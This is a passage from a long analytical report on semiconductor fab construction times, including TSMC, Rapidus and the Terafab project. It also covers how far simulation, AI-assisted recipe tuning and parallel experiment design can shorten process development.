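The data leave out permits and design. They also leave out extensions to existing fabs, which are probably faster because the site already has power, water and trained crews. Exyte's figures include permits and design. Blaschitz gave 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe until a fab can start wafers, compared with about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan. He concluded that building in the West takes twice as long. But his Taiwanese figure seems to come from a single fab that he chose as an example, and a single good case is usually faster than the average. In VerWey's averages for the 2010s,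 the American time is only 43% longer than the Taiwanese one.

Blaschitz mainly credits experience. He said Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the builders do this work every day and don't need the details. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds two other reasons from Exyte: permits are slow, and American crews don't build around the clock.

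### TSMC and Rapidus

Individual projects vary more than the averages do.

| Fab | Construction began | Milestone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Tainan, for 5 nanometres | January 2018 | Volume production, spring 2020 | 27 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | Volume production, late 2024 | 42–44 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | Volume production, December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | By December 2022 | Volume production, planned for third quarter of 2027 | 55–57 |
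| Rapidus, Hokkaido | September 2023 | First lot, June 2025 | 21 |

TSMC moved the first machines into its first Arizona fab in December 2022, 20 months after construction began, and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the machines. Production started in the last quarter of 2024, so fitting out the fab took longer than putting up the building. TSMC had already fitted out many fabs in Taiwan, which suggests that the crews' experience matters as well as the owner's.

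The second Arizona fab's dates are weak evidence of how fast anyone can build, though they look even slower. TSMC first aimed for production there in 2026, later talked of 2027 or 2028 while it waited to see customer demand and government support, and then brought the date forward as AI demand grew. Intel slowed its Ohio project for similar reasons. It broke ground in 2022, aiming for production in 2025, and now plans to start production in 2030 or 2031. TSMC started on a third Arizona fab in April 2025. How long that one takes will be a fair test of whether TSMC has got faster there, because the company now has a trained local workforce and strong reasons to hurry.

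In Taiwan, process development can determine how soon a fab starts production. TrendForce's *Global Acceleration in the Construction of 2nm Wafer Plants* (2024) reported that TSMC would install machines at its N2 fab in Hsinchu from April 2024, run pilot wafers later that year and begin small-scale production in the second quarter of 2025. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, 18 to 20 months after the first machines were installed. TSMC was still raising N2's yield during that time, so faster construction might not have brought volume production forward much.

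On its current schedule, Rapidus will spend longer getting its process to work than it spent building its fab. It broke ground in Chitose, Japan, in September 2023, received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and started its first lot in June 2025. That took 21 months, about as long as Exyte's Taiwanese example, but it excludes design and permits, and Rapidus equipped only a pilot line. The company doesn't expect volume production until the end of 2027 or early 2028.

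### Terafab

Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla, now has the most aggressive schedule. It involves a research fab next to Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas, and a much larger production fab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston.

Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April 2026. *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026) reports that Musk said in October he wanted a working SRAM test chip from there in about May or June 2027. That looks close to impossible if the other reports are right. *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the machines another six, which would put the first wafers in early 2028. The same article says the first EUV scanner will arrive in mid-2027 and sit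 idle until the building is ready. Musk could still meet his date if the chip used an older process that doesn't need EUV, or if someone else made part of it. But Rapidus reportedly had no working SRAM cell 16 months after its first transistors, so installing the machines on time wouldn't be enough.

Reports disagree about when construction of the production fab began. The state announced the project on 6 August 2026, with a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026)). A week later, KTRH reported in a headline that Musk had broken ground (*Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026)). But on 3 December, Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, reported the groundbreaking as new and said SpaceX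 had filed permits as its construction window opened. The August event may have been a ceremony or early earthwork, with the main construction starting only around December.

Musk's target is volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive", put "big error bars" on them and said only that success was "in the set of possible outcomes". Tom's Hardware reports that he also stressed that the timeline was highly aspirational. The comparison with other fabs supports his caution:

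| Pace | Production would start |
|---|---|
| Musk's target | July–December 2028 |
| US average, 2010–2020 | February–June 2029 |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | February–August 2030 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover a start in either August or December 2026. Musk has 19 to 28 months to meet his target, while the American average was 30 months.

Musk has some advantages. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in under a year, although a car factory needs no cleanroom. Gibbons Creek, the production site, had a coal power station until 2018, so it may already have a reservoir and a strong grid connection. Musk also thanked ASML and his other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that the project's buyers have asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. But he didn't answer directly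 when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV scanners. If SpaceX has no reserved place in ASML's queue, it could easily wait longer for the scanners than for the building.

The process may not be ready either. The first phase will probably use Intel's 14A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, and Intel plans volume production on 14A only in 2028. If the research fab starts wafers in early 2028, its engineers will have time for one or two ordinary full-flow rounds before the target date, far too few to develop a process. The plan therefore depends on copying one that already works. The two companies haven't explained how they will work together.

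Manufacturing Dive reports that construction of the first phase should finish in 2028, which leaves little or no time to ramp up production that year. A Texas Comptroller document puts construction of the second phase between 2029 and 2031. Volume production in 2029 or 2030 seems more likely than in 2028, and even that would be quick for a company that has never run a leading-edge fab.

### When does process development need a new building?

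TSMC began full development of N2 in 2021 and moved the first machines into its new N2 fab in Hsinchu in 2024. For about three years, its engineers must have run their wafers in existing buildings. Intel also developed and first produced 18A on its existing lines in Oregon.

Even a newcomer can sometimes start developing a process before it has its own fab. Rapidus engineers worked on the 2-nanometre process at IBM's research site in Albany, New York, while the company's fab in Hokkaido was under construction. Otherwise, development on wafers would have started about two years later.

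A company needs a new building when its existing one can't hold the machines. An older fab may lack the height or floor strength for High-NA scanners. A development line can also run out of space, for example if the company wants to do several times as many experiments in parallel. Adding a wing could then speed up development, but the company would have to decide to build it two years in advance.

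The last stage of development also needs a volume fab, because some faults appear only after thousands of wafers. As long as development takes four years, a company can start building the fab halfway through and have it ready in time. If AI cut development to two years, the company would have to start building at the outset, before it knew which machines the process needed or whether the process would work.

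### What could make construction faster?

In the United States, permits for larger fabs can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 finding by presidential advisers cited in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, the biggest obstacle used to be the Clean Air Act, which requires some permits before construction can start. The paper also warned in 2022 that federal subsidies would trigger a separate environmental review, but Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from that review in 2024. AI could prepare applications faster and help officials check them. The remaining time depends on public consultation and on how many officials the agencies employ, which governments can change.

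Labour is the next constraint. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that few American builders have experience with projects like these. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each person works 200 hours a month, finishing in 30 months takes 5,000 to 6,700 people, which fits Intel's figure of 6,000. Finishing in 15 months would take twice as many, and they would get in each other's way unless they worked in shifts. A site that runs ten hours a day, five days a week, is empty 70% of the time, which leaves a lot of time for extra shifts.

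Capable robots could fill the night shifts and relieve the shortage of pipefitters and electricians, but there is no good evidence yet that robots can do this work on a fab site. Prefabrication is available now. A workshop can assemble and test racks of pipes while crews pour the foundations, which moves work off the critical path without making any of it faster. Blaschitz also recommends "virtual commissioning", which means testing a detailed computer model of the fab to find clashes before construction. AI should be good at this, and it might also give inexperienced crews some of the unwritten know-how of Taiwanese builders.

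Paying more to build faster makes sense when chips are scarce. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a fab's total cost of more than $20 billion, so paying 50% more for it would add 10% to 15% to the total. A fab that sells 30,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each takes in $600 million a month, so opening six months early would bring in $3.6 billion sooner.

The best current estimate is that a large fab takes at least about 20 months from design to first wafers, assuming experienced crews and machines that arrive on time. If design and permits take five of those months, a company that reuses an old design on a site that already has permits could start wafers after 15. Round-the-clock work and more prefabrication might cut that to about a year, but no leading-edge fab has come close to that speed. The first finished chips would come one to four months after the first wafers are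 started.

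## How far can simulation replace test wafers?

Simulation already replaces many test wafers for individual steps. The best example is printing, where chipmakers correct every leading-edge mask in software before it is made. Simulation has replaced far fewer full-flow runs. Engineers do these runs partly to discover problems nobody expected, and a simulation contains only the physics and faults that someone put into it. AI can make simulations faster and easier to set up, but they would still need measurements from real wafers.

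In *Optimizing Plasma-Assisted Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing*, Jambunathan, Nonaka and colleagues (2026) still describe process design as costly trial and error. They were arguing for a "digital twin", a simulation detailed enough to stand in for the real process, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

### Six levels of simulation

No single program simulates everything from atoms to finished chips. Engineers use separate simulations for different scales and often feed the results of one into another.

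| Level | What the computer works out | What real wafers must supply | What it mainly replaces today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms and surface reactions | How often an arriving atom sticks, reacts or knocks another loose | Etch and growth rates to check against | Some early tests of materials and gases |
| Plasma and reactor | Density and energy of the particles near the wafer | Reaction rates and chamber measurements | Some trial settings and prototype chambers |
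| Shape of one feature | The changing profile of a trench or hole | Cross-sections | Some short-loop runs |
| Transistor | Currents and voltages, given the shape and materials | Electrical measurements | Many comparisons of transistor designs |
| Printed pattern | Where the edges of each printed shape fall | Measured widths of test patterns | Most trial masks |
| Whole flow | The 3D structure after each step | Cross-sections and measurements between steps | Some full-flow runs that would have revealed a bad shape |

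Quantum-mechanical calculations can find the forces between atoms with little fitting to experiments, but they are very slow. TU Wien's *AI for Microelectronics* describes training a machine-learning model on small calculations of this kind. With that model, researchers can simulate fluorine etching silicon one atomic layer at a time, which would take far too long to calculate directly. But each simulation step covers about a femtosecond, so one second of etching would take about 10¹⁵ steps. Researchers therefore use atomic simulations to estimate reaction rates, which they then use in larger-scale models.

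The estimates can be far off because the rate depends exponentially on an energy barrier, as with the heat-driven reactions described earlier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier, which is common in these calculations, changes the calculated rate by a factor of nearly 50.

### Teaching a neural network to imitate a plasma

Most etching steps use a plasma, a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons. A plasma simulation calculates how the charged particles and the electric field affect each other throughout the chamber. According to *Enhancing plasma etching efficiency via physics-based modeling and machine learning* (2026), one run often takes hours, so trying thousands of settings one after another is impractical. A surrogate model is a neural network trained to produce nearly the same results as the simulation in a fraction of the time.

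Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Plasma II*, built six neural-network surrogates for a simulation of a standard research chamber. They chose 1,200 combinations of gas pressure, voltage, frequency and electrode gap, spread across the range of interest, and ran the full simulation for each one, which took 5.32 processor-hours on average. They trained the networks on 1,000 of the results, used 100 to decide when to stop training and kept 100 for the final test. For each combination, a network had to predict maps of electron density, ion density, electron energy and electric potential in the chamber.

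The best network's average error across the chamber was 0.85%. Next to the wafer, where the ions do the etching, its error in ion density was 2.8%. Another network had an error of 15% there, although its error for the whole chamber was only 1.6%. The layer next to the wafer is thin, so it had little weight in training. When the researchers increased that weight, the best network's error there fell to 2.1%.

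These figures measure how well the network copies the simulation, which may itself be wrong. *AI4Plasma I* (Zou, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with a fixed gap, reported a copying error of only 0.13%. But doubling the number of grid points in each direction changed the simulation's own plasma density by about 10% and its electron temperature by 21%. Both projects also used only argon, which is chemically inert, whereas etching plasmas contain reactive gases that break up into many kinds of particle, each with its own reactions.

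Yang and colleagues don't report how long a prediction takes, but networks this small usually need well under a second. If a prediction took a tenth of a second, the surrogate would be about 190,000 times as fast as the simulation. At a typical cloud price of five cents per processor-hour, the 1,200 simulations would cost roughly $300, or 1% to 2% of the price of one advanced wafer. So for a simple plasma, computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Finding out whether the simulation matches a real chamber is harder.

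### From one trench to a transistor

A few real measurements can make a simulation much more accurate. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, simulated the deep trenches used in sensors and in vertical connections through chips. With default settings, their simulator got the depth wrong by more than 80%. They adjusted eight numbers, which represent the supply of ions and neutral particles at each stage of the etch, until the simulation matched cross-sections of real trenches. They tested two recipes, each on eight trenches they hadn't used for the adjustment, and the average depth error fell to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other.

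About ten cross-sections were enough. With six, the depth error was seven times as large. The ten could probably come from about five wafers, since one wafer can hold trenches of different widths.

A language model helped choose which numbers to try. After ten rounds of search, random changes had reduced the combined error score to 1.86, while the language model's suggestions and a surrogate that screened candidates had reduced it to 0.40. This saved computation, but the researchers still needed the same cross-sections.

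The main weakness is that each set of fitted numbers applies to one recipe. The test trenches differed from those used for fitting in width and number of etching cycles, but the gas flows and power settings were the same. Developing a process largely means changing such settings, so engineers would need new cross-sections just when a prediction would be most useful. The trenches were also several micrometres wide. Even if the same accuracy carried over to a 50-nanometre etch, an error of 1% to 3% would be 0.5 to 1.5 nanometres, which is a lot when a nanosheet is about 5 nanometres thick.

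Transistor simulation has a similar problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration With Expert Modules* warns that default settings often can't give accurate numbers for a particular process, and calls feedback from test wafers essential. Calibrated simulations are generally good at predicting the effects of small changes to a known transistor, but less reliable for a new material or structure. Synopsys' *ML-Enhanced TCAD Calibration With 10x Reduction in Time to Results* (2025) claims that machine learning makes calibration ten times as fast, but engineers would still have to wait for the wafers that supply the data.

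### Why lithography is the strongest case

Light bends around the edges of the shapes on a mask, so without correction the printed corners would be rounded and the ends of lines too short. Software compensates by distorting the shapes on the mask, a step called optical proximity correction. Chipmakers use it for every leading-edge mask.

Simulation works well for lithography because physicists understand the optics. The chemistry of the photoresist is less certain, but engineers can calibrate their models with measurements from test wafers. A single test mask can print thousands of different patterns, so one wafer supplies plenty of data, and engineers can measure it soon after printing. Models calibrated this way usually predict the width of a printed line to within about a nanometre. Synopsys' *Predicting Silicon Behavior Years before Test Wafers* says the company's software can also predict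 failure rates before any test wafers exist, though this is the vendor's own claim.

The corrections still take a lot of engineering. A correction recipe may contain a few dozen lines of general settings and thousands or tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns, and a rule that fixes one pattern can make another worse.

*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to do this work. The model reads the recipe and the latest errors, proposes a change, runs the correction software and records lessons for the next attempt. The researchers tested it on 20 small pieces of chip layout, ten from the layer that forms transistor gates and ten from the first layer of wiring. Each method could run the commercial correction software ten times per piece. The table gives each piece's largest error in the position of a printed edge, averaged over the ten pieces from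 each layer.

| Method | How it works | Gates (nm) | Wiring (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | No changes | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Numerical search over preset settings | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Static Harness | Language model with fixed guidance | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Language model that stores reusable lessons | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| Textual Memory | Language model that summarises past attempts | 17.3 | 19.0 |
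| Raw Actor | Language model that reacts to the latest results | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| ACE | Language model that maintains a playbook | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| ReAct | Language model that alternates reasoning and tool use | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve | Language model with process manuals, layout analysis and revised notes | 5.4 | 15.7 |

VPEvolve did much better than all seven baselines on gates and somewhat better on wiring. Its growing notes account for only a small part of this, since a version that kept no record of earlier attempts still reached 8.1 nanometres on gates and 16.1 on wiring. Most of the gain probably came from the manuals and layout-analysis tools. Running the software 100 times instead of ten also helped, bringing one piece of wiring down to 10.9 nanometres.

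Li and colleagues ran all of these tests in software and printed no wafers. The recipes improved according to a fixed model of printing, and any mistake in that model would carry over to the mask. Their layouts came from a free academic design kit for a 45-nanometre process, and the ten pieces per layer covered about a hundred-thousandth of the area of a 1 cm² chip. The remaining wiring errors would be far too large for a leading-edge process, whose finest wires are less than 20 nanometres wide. VPEvolve is good evidence that AI can take over some of the engineers' work on correction recipes, but it would do less to reduce the number of test wafers, because engineers already do most of this work in software.

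### Building a chip virtually

Virtual fabrication software simulates the whole process flow in order and builds a 3D model of the chip. Engineers usually specify what each step does, rather than having the software calculate the chemistry. For example, they might specify that an etch removes 50 nanometres and leaves slightly sloping walls, and the software works out the resulting shape and how it affects later steps. A virtual run typically takes days instead of months.

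Here too, the software needs calibration. Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Model Precision* describes a model with 33 adjustable variables, ten of which mattered most, for simulating fin-shaped transistors. After calibration, the model predicted fin width and etch depth to within a nanometre.

The most ambitious published example comes from Lam Research, which makes etching machines and sells simulation software. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes how Lam's engineers simulated a full nanosheet process and checked for more than ten kinds of failure. When they varied the steps around the original settings, only 1.6% of the simulated structures passed. They then used machine learning to choose new target dimensions, and 87.2% passed.

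In the original simulation, one kind of short circuit affected about 80% of structures and another about 69%. On a real wafer, faults this common would hide each other, but software can count each kind separately and adjust for all of them at once. If that avoids two consecutive trips through the fab, it saves about eight months.

But the 87.2% is a simulated pass rate. Lam calibrated the model with measurements from real wafers, but the article gives no measured yield before or after the change. The engineers also chose the list of failures in advance, so the result doesn't cover faults outside that list.

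### Is yield impossible to simulate?

People who argue that yield can't be simulated usually cite unknown surface chemistry, contamination, machine drift, interactions between distant steps and rare defects. These obstacles need different solutions. Sometimes engineers know the physics but lack the computing power, and sometimes they lack a measurement. They may also not know that a cause exists, and then faster computers and better calibration won't help until someone suspects it.

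Computing power partly limits simulations of surface chemistry, though machine-learning models of atoms are easing that limit. Missing data is probably the bigger limit. *Towards digital twins for semiconductor chip fabrication* explains that conditions near the wafer are often too harsh and cramped for comprehensive measurements. Jia and colleagues got around this by fitting their simulation to the finished trenches, without knowing exactly which particles had reached them. A simulation can therefore make good predictions for a recipe that engineers have already run, even with incomplete knowledge of the chemistry, but that missing knowledge is a serious problem for a new recipe.

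Contamination is the strongest argument for still needing test wafers. A leaking seal or a trace of metal in a cleaning acid won't appear in a simulation unless someone thinks to include it. Engineers can calculate yield from a known defect density, using the formulas given earlier, but they can't calculate how many particles a new machine will shed. Simulation is more useful once they suspect a particular cause. For example, they can add a thin residue to the model and check whether it would produce the fault they saw.

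The difficulty in modeling machine drift is mostly getting the data. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses data from wafers etched in groups of ten, without cleaning the chamber in between. The chamber's condition changed gradually, and the etching drifted with it. Sensors recorded the machine's settings and the light from the plasma throughout, so a model can learn the drift from these recordings. A new process on a new machine has no such recordings yet. *Transfer Learning Model with Simulation and Experimental Data for Tool Virtualization* proposes combining simulated and real data, because a simulator alone is too hard to build and machine learning alone needs too many experiments.

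Simulation can catch more of the interactions between distant steps than critics suggest. A flow of 1,900 steps has about 1.8 million pairs of steps, far more than any fab could test. Virtual fabrication can trace a badly shaped fin to the short circuit it causes hundreds of steps later. It can also quantify how mechanical stress deforms a structure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Virtual Fabrication And Its Applications*. But it would probably still miss the defect caused by the shortened clean in the earlier example. If the model assumes that every clean removes all the residue, the simulated metal always sticks and no void forms.

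Some rare defects are also predictable. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from an older 193-nanometre scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and by chance some spots receive too few to print properly. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and adjust the mask to make it less likely. Siemens reports that it worked with the Belgian research centre imec to cut such failures by orders of magnitude, and that they confirmed the reduction on wafers. Stray particles and rare machine faults are much harder to predict.

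Nobody can calculate the yield of a new process in advance, but engineers can often make progress without that number. To choose the next experiment, they only need to know which of several changes is most likely to help, and a simulation can rank the changes correctly even if its yield estimate is badly wrong.

### When do small errors add up?

Suppose a simulation makes an error of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps. If every error increases the same quantity, the final result is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the correct value. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the typical total error is 0.1% × √1,000, or about 3%.

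Faults that a simulation leaves out can't cancel each other out, because they all lower the yield. If an omitted fault ruins 0.1% of chips at each of 1,000 process steps, the real yield is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, while the simulation predicts 100%.

Errors in dimensions usually compound much less than in the worst case. Different steps mostly affect different dimensions. The thickness of a wire near the top of the chip, for example, hardly depends on the width of the transistors below. Some steps also remove earlier errors, as when polishing flattens an uneven film. And engineers can replace simulated dimensions with measured ones. If they did so every 50 steps, errors of 0.1% per step, all in the same direction, would add up to about 5% before the next correction.

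Small errors in a simulation can have large effects. *Machine learning for advancing low-temperature plasma modeling and simulation* (Trieschmann, Vialetto and Gergs, 2023) describes a neural network that predicted the electric potential in a plasma with an error of only about 0.01%. But the force on each particle depends on how steeply the potential changes from place to place, which the network captured less accurately, so the simulated particles' motion became significantly wrong over time. Chips are also sensitive to small errors near a threshold. A contact can move a nanometre closer to a gate without any effect, but the next nanometre may cause a short circuit.

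### How could anyone tell that simulation is replacing full-flow runs?

The most direct evidence that simulation can replace test wafers would be a chipmaker's records showing that a new node needed fewer consecutive full-flow rounds than an equally difficult earlier one. Chipmakers don't publish such records, and even these could understate the benefit of simulation, because a company with better simulations might attempt a more ambitious process and run just as many wafers.

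Blind predictions would be easier to interpret. Before a lot finishes, engineers would record which test structures the simulation predicts will fail and how often, then compare those predictions with the results. The simulation should at least be more accurate than assuming the next lot will look like the last one. Engineers should also test it on recipes that have changed since its calibration, because the trench simulation would have needed new measurements for those.

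Another sign that simulation was replacing full-flow runs would be if engineers more often adopted changes without waiting for a full-flow result, and didn't have to reverse more of those changes later. If they still waited for the wafers every time, simulation would only be helping them choose what to run.

Some of the claims above would be fairly easy to test. Someone could make masks with VPEvolve's corrections and with the starting recipe. Within days of receiving the masks, they could print both and measure the edges. For Lam's virtual process, a chipmaker could split a lot of wafers between the original and the optimised dimensions and compare the measured failure rates. That would take one trip through the fab, or about four months.

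## How far can better-chosen and parallel experiments replace waiting?

A development team can save time by choosing more informative experiments and running more of them at once, even if wafers move no faster. For many problems, a few dozen well-planned wafers in one round can replace several rounds. The main exception is a fault that stays hidden until engineers fix another one. Extra wafers help with that only if someone guesses the first fix in advance.

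### Many trials in one lot

The simplest method is to split a lot. When the lot reaches the step under study, technicians divide its 25 wafers into groups, give each group a different recipe, and reunite them for the rest of the flow. If one group keeps the standard recipe, engineers can compare the others with wafers that were otherwise processed the same way.

Engineers can also learn more from the same number of wafers by changing several settings at once. Suppose they want to know how 11 settings of an etching machine affect the width of a hole. Changing one setting at a time takes 12 wafers, one with standard settings and 11 with a single setting changed. The estimated effect of each setting is then the difference between two wafers, which may be mostly chance. A design published in 1946 by the statisticians Robin Plackett and Peter Burman also uses 12 wafers, but each setting is high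 on six of them and low on the other six. Comparing the average hole widths of those two groups is as precise as repeating the one-at-a-time plan six times, which would take 72 wafers.

This design assumes that the settings act independently. If higher pressure helps only at high power, the averages can mislead, and testing every combination of high and low would take 2,048 wafers. Adjusting one setting at a time is also slow. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), a person tuned four settings of a real film-growing machine this way and needed 58 runs to nearly match the best result an algorithm had found. The four sweeps also had to run in sequence, because each used the best values from the earlier ones.

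A test chip adds parallel trials without adding wafers, because every wafer carries thousands of versions of a contact or wire. But a test chip can vary only the features drawn on the mask. A new temperature or gas mixture usually affects the whole wafer, so each setting needs its own wafer. Exposure is an exception. A scanner prints a wafer one small area at a time and can change the dose and focus between areas, so a single wafer can test dozens of combinations.

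### Starting in the middle

In a short loop for studying how metal fills a contact, engineers can coat plain wafers with an insulator, etch holes, fill them and cut some of them open. Each round takes eight days, including a day in the lab, so nearly 16 rounds fit into the 127 days that a full-flow round takes with an ordinary lot. Engineers can therefore run short-loop trials one after another without losing much time. Running trials in parallel saves much more time in the full flow, where each extra round adds four months.

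However, plain wafers lack the residues, uneven surfaces and stresses that hundreds of earlier steps leave behind. In the earlier example, where a shortened clean causes voids, a short loop that left out the clean would have produced void-free contacts.

A fab can also keep partly processed wafers in reserve. If it parks some at days 30, 60 and 90 of a 120-day flow, engineers testing a change can start from the last parking point before the step they want to change. For a step chosen at random, the remaining processing then takes 75 days on average instead of 120. The fab has to choose the parking points carefully, since exposed silicon and metal oxidise in air. Parked wafers also become outdated when engineers change an earlier step.

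### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research turned process development into a game to test how much the choice of experiments matters. Players tuned a simulated plasma etch of a deep, narrow hole by choosing values for 11 settings, and the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets, and players tried to meet them at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, based on real laboratory costs.

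Six engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three beginners. The experienced engineers spent about half as much as the beginners to make the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet every target at once.

The researchers compared the engineers with three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. The algorithms were given no information about etching. Each started with 32 random recipes, then chose one at a time. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. They normally stopped an attempt once it had cost $105,000, but one that they let continue reached the target at $739,000.

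Costs were lowest when the engineer started the work and an algorithm finished it. The total usually exceeded $105,000 if the engineer handed over very early, while a late handover meant the engineer had already spent too much on slow fine-tuning. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median total was $52,000, about half of what the engineer spent alone.

Halving the cost probably didn't halve the time. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, so $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch. Suppose the engineer spent $20,000 on four batches before handing over to an algorithm. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 more batches, making 20 in total, almost as many as the 21 the engineer would need alone. An algorithm that proposed four recipes at a time might waste some of them but would probably finish much sooner.

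### What later work changed

The engineers' main advantage in 2023 was knowing roughly how plasmas behave. Newer methods can supply some of that knowledge. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to imitate the etching machine and another to find the settings that would produce the desired hole. The method met the same targets in five iterations, which the researchers compare with at least 20 for the engineer-and-algorithm combination and 84 for a senior engineer.

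The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The 84 matches the number of recipes the best engineer tried, not the number of rounds, and the five iterations don't include the data needed to train the first network. All the tests were simulated. Each correction uses the slope of the machine's response to every setting, which a simulation can calculate but which would have to be measured on a real machine. Measuring 11 slopes would take about 12 trials per iteration, or 60 in total. If each set of 12 trials could run in parallel, though, five rounds would still be enough.

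Language models can also start tuning a process without data from it. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune two settings of a simulated deposition process. For a slow-reacting process, GPT-5 started from a poor guess, ran an average of 18 trials in six rounds, and stopped with the film growing at only 86% of its full rate. With a better starting guess, it reached 99% after about eight trials in four rounds. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

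A fab could solve that two-setting problem with much less intelligence. A grid of five values for each setting has 25 combinations, which fit in one lot, and one more round could refine the best of them. But a full grid for 11 settings with five values each would take 49 million wafers, so choosing trials well matters most when there are many settings.

The best test on real wafers involved laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose 11 settings for three laser passes, while a technician ran the machine. The search took about three weeks and four production wafers. An expert normally needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved expert labour but not time.

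The best recipe the algorithm tried during the search met all the requirements but was slightly slower than the expert's, at 2.81 wafers an hour instead of 3.01. A recipe predicted by the algorithm's final model reached 3.25, and an expert then refined it to reach 4.03 with similar chip strength. In the etching game, the opposite order worked, with the human starting and the algorithm finishing.

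The researchers saved some time by postponing the slowest measurements. Testing the strength of the chips from one recipe meant breaking 20 of them, so the algorithm first searched with only microscope inspections, in batches of three recipes. It added strength tests once it had narrowed the range. Chipmakers developing a process can likewise reject bad recipes with quick measurements before sending samples to the failure lab.

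### One round or ten?

Suppose a process has 1,024 new steps, one of which ruins every chip, and each step has an older version that works. Engineers can run a wafer with half of the new steps and the old versions of the rest. If the wafer fails, the faulty step is among the new ones they used. Otherwise, it is among the ones they replaced. Halving the remaining candidates each time takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 127 days per round, the search takes about three and a half years.

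Engineers could also find the faulty step in a single round with ten wafers. They number the steps from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first wafer gets the new version of every step whose first digit is 1, the second wafer gets the new version of every step whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only wafers 1, 4 and 9 fail, the faulty step is the one with 1s in only those three positions. All ten wafers can run at the same time because engineers don't need the result from one to plan the next.

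Real processes are rarely this simple, because new steps often don't work with old ones, as Intel found at 10 nanometres. If two steps are faulty, their patterns overlap, and engineers need at least 19 wafers to tell all the possible pairs apart, which is still fewer than one lot contains.

Other searches gain less from running in parallel. Suppose engineers want to find the shortest of 1,024 possible cleaning times that removes all the residue. Each wafer shows only whether one cleaning time was long enough. Testing *w* wafers at evenly spaced times divides the remaining range into *w* + 1 parts.

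| Wafers per round | Rounds | Total wafers | Time at 127 days per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,270 days |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 635 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 254 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 127 days |

Using 31 wafers per round instead of one saves almost three years. Increasing that to 1,023 saves only four more months and takes 16 times as many wafers in total.

Hidden faults, such as one masked by the void in the earlier example, are harder to find with parallel experiments, because running more wafers with the same void doesn't reveal them. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in mask-correction software, where repairing the worst printing error can leave a different error as the worst. Trying again is quick in software, but in a fab it can take another four months.

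Engineers can sometimes get around this problem by testing several guesses at once. If they try five possible fixes for the void and one works, those wafers also reveal the next fault. If they suspect a chain of three faults and have five possible fixes for each, they can test all 125 combinations in five 25-wafer lots, replacing three rounds with one. This requires them to suspect the later faults before seeing them, so a better engineer or AI model could save whole rounds, though a fault that nobody suspects will still add one.

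### What stops a fab from running everything at once?

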